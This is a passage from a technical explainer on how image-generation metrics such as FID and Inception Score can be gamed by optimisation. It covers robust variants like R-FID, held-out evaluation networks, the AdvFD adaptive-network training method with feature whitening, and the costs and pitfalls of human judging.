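L is the classification error, and κ limits how much an image can change. The network learns to give nearly the same answer for changes smaller than κ. The team named the resulting score R-FID and tested it with κ = 64 and κ = 128.

They repeated their attacks with the robust network itself as the target, so this remedy has faced a direct attack. The table shows the effect of small changes to ImageNet photographs, made to worsen the score as much as possible:

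| Largest change per pixel value | FID | R-FID, κ = 64 | R-FID, κ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,929 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | | 293.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | | 657.9 | 264.6 |

The two networks have different scales, so obvious image damage serves as a reference point. With κ = 128, heavy, clearly visible random noise gave ImageNet photographs an R-FID of 198, and strong blur gave 89. A targeted change of at most 0.03 per pixel value, under 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, gave 265. R-FID is much harder to distort than FID, but a targeted change can still raise it more than obvious damage does.

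The opposite test, with noise optimised to match the features of photographs, matters more for gaming. This noise had an R-FID of 340, worse than the heavily degraded photographs, whereas the same procedure had reached an FID of 1.05. The robust version of the Inception Score also resisted the attack. On CIFAR-10, optimised noise scored 1.01, almost the minimum, and photographs scored 9.94. These attacks took 100 gradient steps, and longer ones might be more successful.

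R-FID can resist attack without being a good measure of realism. StyleGAN2's portraits had an R-FID of 113.8 against FFHQ, while two halves of FFHQ scored 0.006 against each other. Alfarra and colleagues see this as a strength because the score clearly separates generated portraits from real ones. But the same portraits had an FID of 2.65 and looked convincing, so the network may be responding to differences that matter little to people. The team did not compare R-FID with human ratings. When they attacked it through StyleGAN2's inputs, the score rose to 162.8 and the portraits became badly degraded. At least in that experiment, a large change in R-FID required a large visible change.

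Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found a more striking effect of robust training in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They used almost the same procedure as Barratt and Sharma, choosing a class and then adjusting an image's pixels to raise the probability of that class. Their classifier was a robust ResNet-50. They drew each starting image x₀ at random from a Gaussian fitted to the pixels of the chosen class, and kept the adjusted image within a fixed distance of x₀. This produced recognisable and varied animals and objects, whereas an ordinary classifier would have become confident about images that still looked like blur.

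| Images | IS on ImageNet | IS on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 331.9 | 11.2 |
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 7.5 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 9.2 |

On ImageNet, a classifier used without a generator beat BigGAN, the leading GAN, by Inception Score, but its FID was much worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so Inception-v3 classifies them with high confidence. BigGAN was trained against a discriminator, which pushed its images as a whole to resemble real ones. The image sizes also differed slightly (224 pixels for the classifier and 256 for BigGAN), but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap in FID.

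Raising a robust network's score tends to add visible content to an image, such as the stripes of a zebra, because changes too small to see have little effect on the score. That content only has to raise the classifier's score, so a picture with every sign of a zebra can still be a poor imitation of a photograph. Robust training also lowers accuracy. The network that made these images classified only 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so a score from a robust network may miss fine distinctions that an ordinary network would detect.

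### Keeping a network out of training

A researcher can train on one network and check the result with another, even if both can be fooled. A real improvement, such as adding a missing head to a dog, should lower the distance in both feature spaces. But the optimiser follows only the first network's gradients, so a texture that exploits that network's exact weights is less likely to affect the second. A large improvement on the first network with almost none on the second is a warning sign, as in the resampling of StyleGAN2's portraits.

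Judging images with a held-out network works only if its weaknesses differ from those of the network used to optimise them. Santurkar and colleagues optimised images on a ResNet-50 and measured them with Inception-v3, so Inception-v3 was technically held out. The images still got an excellent IS, since both networks had learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs. A held-out network should differ in its training data and task, and preferably in its architecture.

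Independence also wears out with use. Suppose a team has several equally good versions of a generator and measures each with a held-out network whose score has a random error of standard deviation s. If the team reports only the version with the best score, the expected advantage over the average is:

| Versions compared | Advantage due to chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s |
| 100 | 2.5 s |
| 1,000 | 3.2 s |

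This advantage is not real, but it grows slowly, roughly as s√(2 ln k) for k versions, so a few comparisons do little harm. Some of a network's errors, however, are systematic. If it consistently gives better scores to images with a certain texture, repeated selection will favour generators that produce that texture, and measuring more images will not remove the bias. When a whole field uses the same network to choose its methods, the network becomes part of the optimisation even though no gradient passes through it.

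*AdvFD*, for example, uses three held-out networks for its main comparison: ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. For JiT generators, it gives the new part of the loss a weight of 0.10, the value with the best held-out average in a trial on JiT-B. This probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. However, every other weight in the trial also beat plain FD-loss on the held-out average, so tuning cannot explain the whole gain. A network used in neither training nor tuning would give a cleaner estimate.

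### Letting the network learn

*AdvFD* addresses Fréchet hacking by adding a network that changes during training. The generator still trains on the Fréchet distance in three fixed networks, as in FD-loss. A fourth network starts as a copy of Inception-v3, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold all four networks fixed and update the generator to reduce the distances in their feature spaces.
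2. Hold the generator fixed and update the fourth network to increase the distance between real and generated images.

The second step happens once every two generator updates. The fourth network enters the loss after 1,000 generator steps, and its weight rises gradually over the next 4,000. Whenever the generator learns to match one set of features, the network can shift to features that still differ.

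Learning can also compensate for the limits of the formula. For example, FID does not distinguish the ±1 feature from a standard normal one, but if the network learns to output the feature's fourth power, the means differ.

Without a safeguard, the network could increase the distance by making its features larger. If it multiplies every feature by c, the Fréchet distance grows by c², though it has found no new difference between the images. AdvFD prevents this by whitening the features. It subtracts the mean of the real features and rescales them so that the real images have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations:

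f̄(x) = (f(x) − μᵣ)(Σᵣ + εI)^(−½)

The small constant ε keeps the calculation stable when the real features hardly vary. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 in generated ones. The raw distance is 2² + 1² = 5. If the network multiplies the feature by 10, the distance becomes 500. After whitening, the generated mean is 0.5 and the generated standard deviation is 0.75, so the distance is 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125, with or without the factor of 10.

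The experiments on JiT-B show how much the details matter. The last column is the average distance ratio over the three held-out networks, on a scale where real validation photographs score 1:

| Training method for JiT-B | FID | FDr6 | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with three fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| The same with a PatchGAN discriminator | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| The same with a frozen fourth network | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
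| AdvFD without whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

Without whitening, the features grew by several orders of magnitude and the images degraded severely. Freezing the fourth network made all three measures worse than leaving it out. *AdvFD* attributes this to the extra weight on one fixed set of features. The extra network alone also cannot explain the gain, because the frozen version had the same architecture as the trainable one but could not adapt.

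AdvFD resembles a GAN because its network, like a GAN's discriminator, learns during training. But a discriminator normally scores each image, or each patch of an image, for realism, and the generator tries to raise that score. AdvFD's network gives each image a list of features, and the loss compares their mean and covariance across a whole population of images, so it also penalises a lack of variety directly. Adding PatchGAN, a discriminator that scores small patches, improved FID but worsened the held-out average, though a different discriminator design or more tuning might have worked better.

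On the larger JiT-L, AdvFD lowered the held-out average from 5.46 to 3.20, closing about half the remaining gap to photographs. FID fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so anyone judging by FID would have missed most of the improvement. The gains were much smaller for pMF, the other family of generators. For pMF-H, the held-out average fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

These results show that an adaptive network can improve training, but it cannot replace a fixed score. Its features change between training steps and between generators, so its distances cannot rank models. The evidence for AdvFD therefore comes from fixed networks and from sample images that look cleaner. The paper has no human study to confirm that people prefer these images.

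### People as judges

Jayasumana and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for text-to-image research, but also note its cost. Measuring how often people prefer one generator to another to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 2,400 independent votes. Comparing every pair of the 22 generator settings in the FD-loss evaluation would mean 231 comparisons, or more than 550,000 votes. The real number would be higher, because votes from one person are not fully independent. A team cannot do this for every saved version of a model, so automatic scores will remain in use even where people are the better judges.

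People also make errors. The participants in the study by Nierula and colleagues often disagreed, and they judged the best generated faces to be real more often than they did actual photographs. A generator's result can also depend on how much practice the judges have had, as with the Mechanical Turk workers in the original IS experiment. For crops or medical scans, a fair test may need specialists, who are harder to recruit and more expensive.

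The design of a study determines which faults people can find. Someone who looks at one portrait at a time cannot tell that a generator makes only a few kinds of face, or that it has copied a training photograph. The FD-loss study partly avoided the first problem by showing people grids of nine images from the same class, which made obvious repetition visible. People would still miss rarer gaps in variety, and finding copies requires searching the training set.

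Human votes can become a target too. If a team tunes truncation by asking which single portraits look best, it will tend to choose clean, typical faces and lose variety, even if every vote is honest. If the team trains a network to predict the votes, as in ImageReward, a generator can exploit that network's score as well. Votes are most useful as a check when the team collects them after tuning, from people who do not know which generator made each image, and alongside separate tests for variety and copying.
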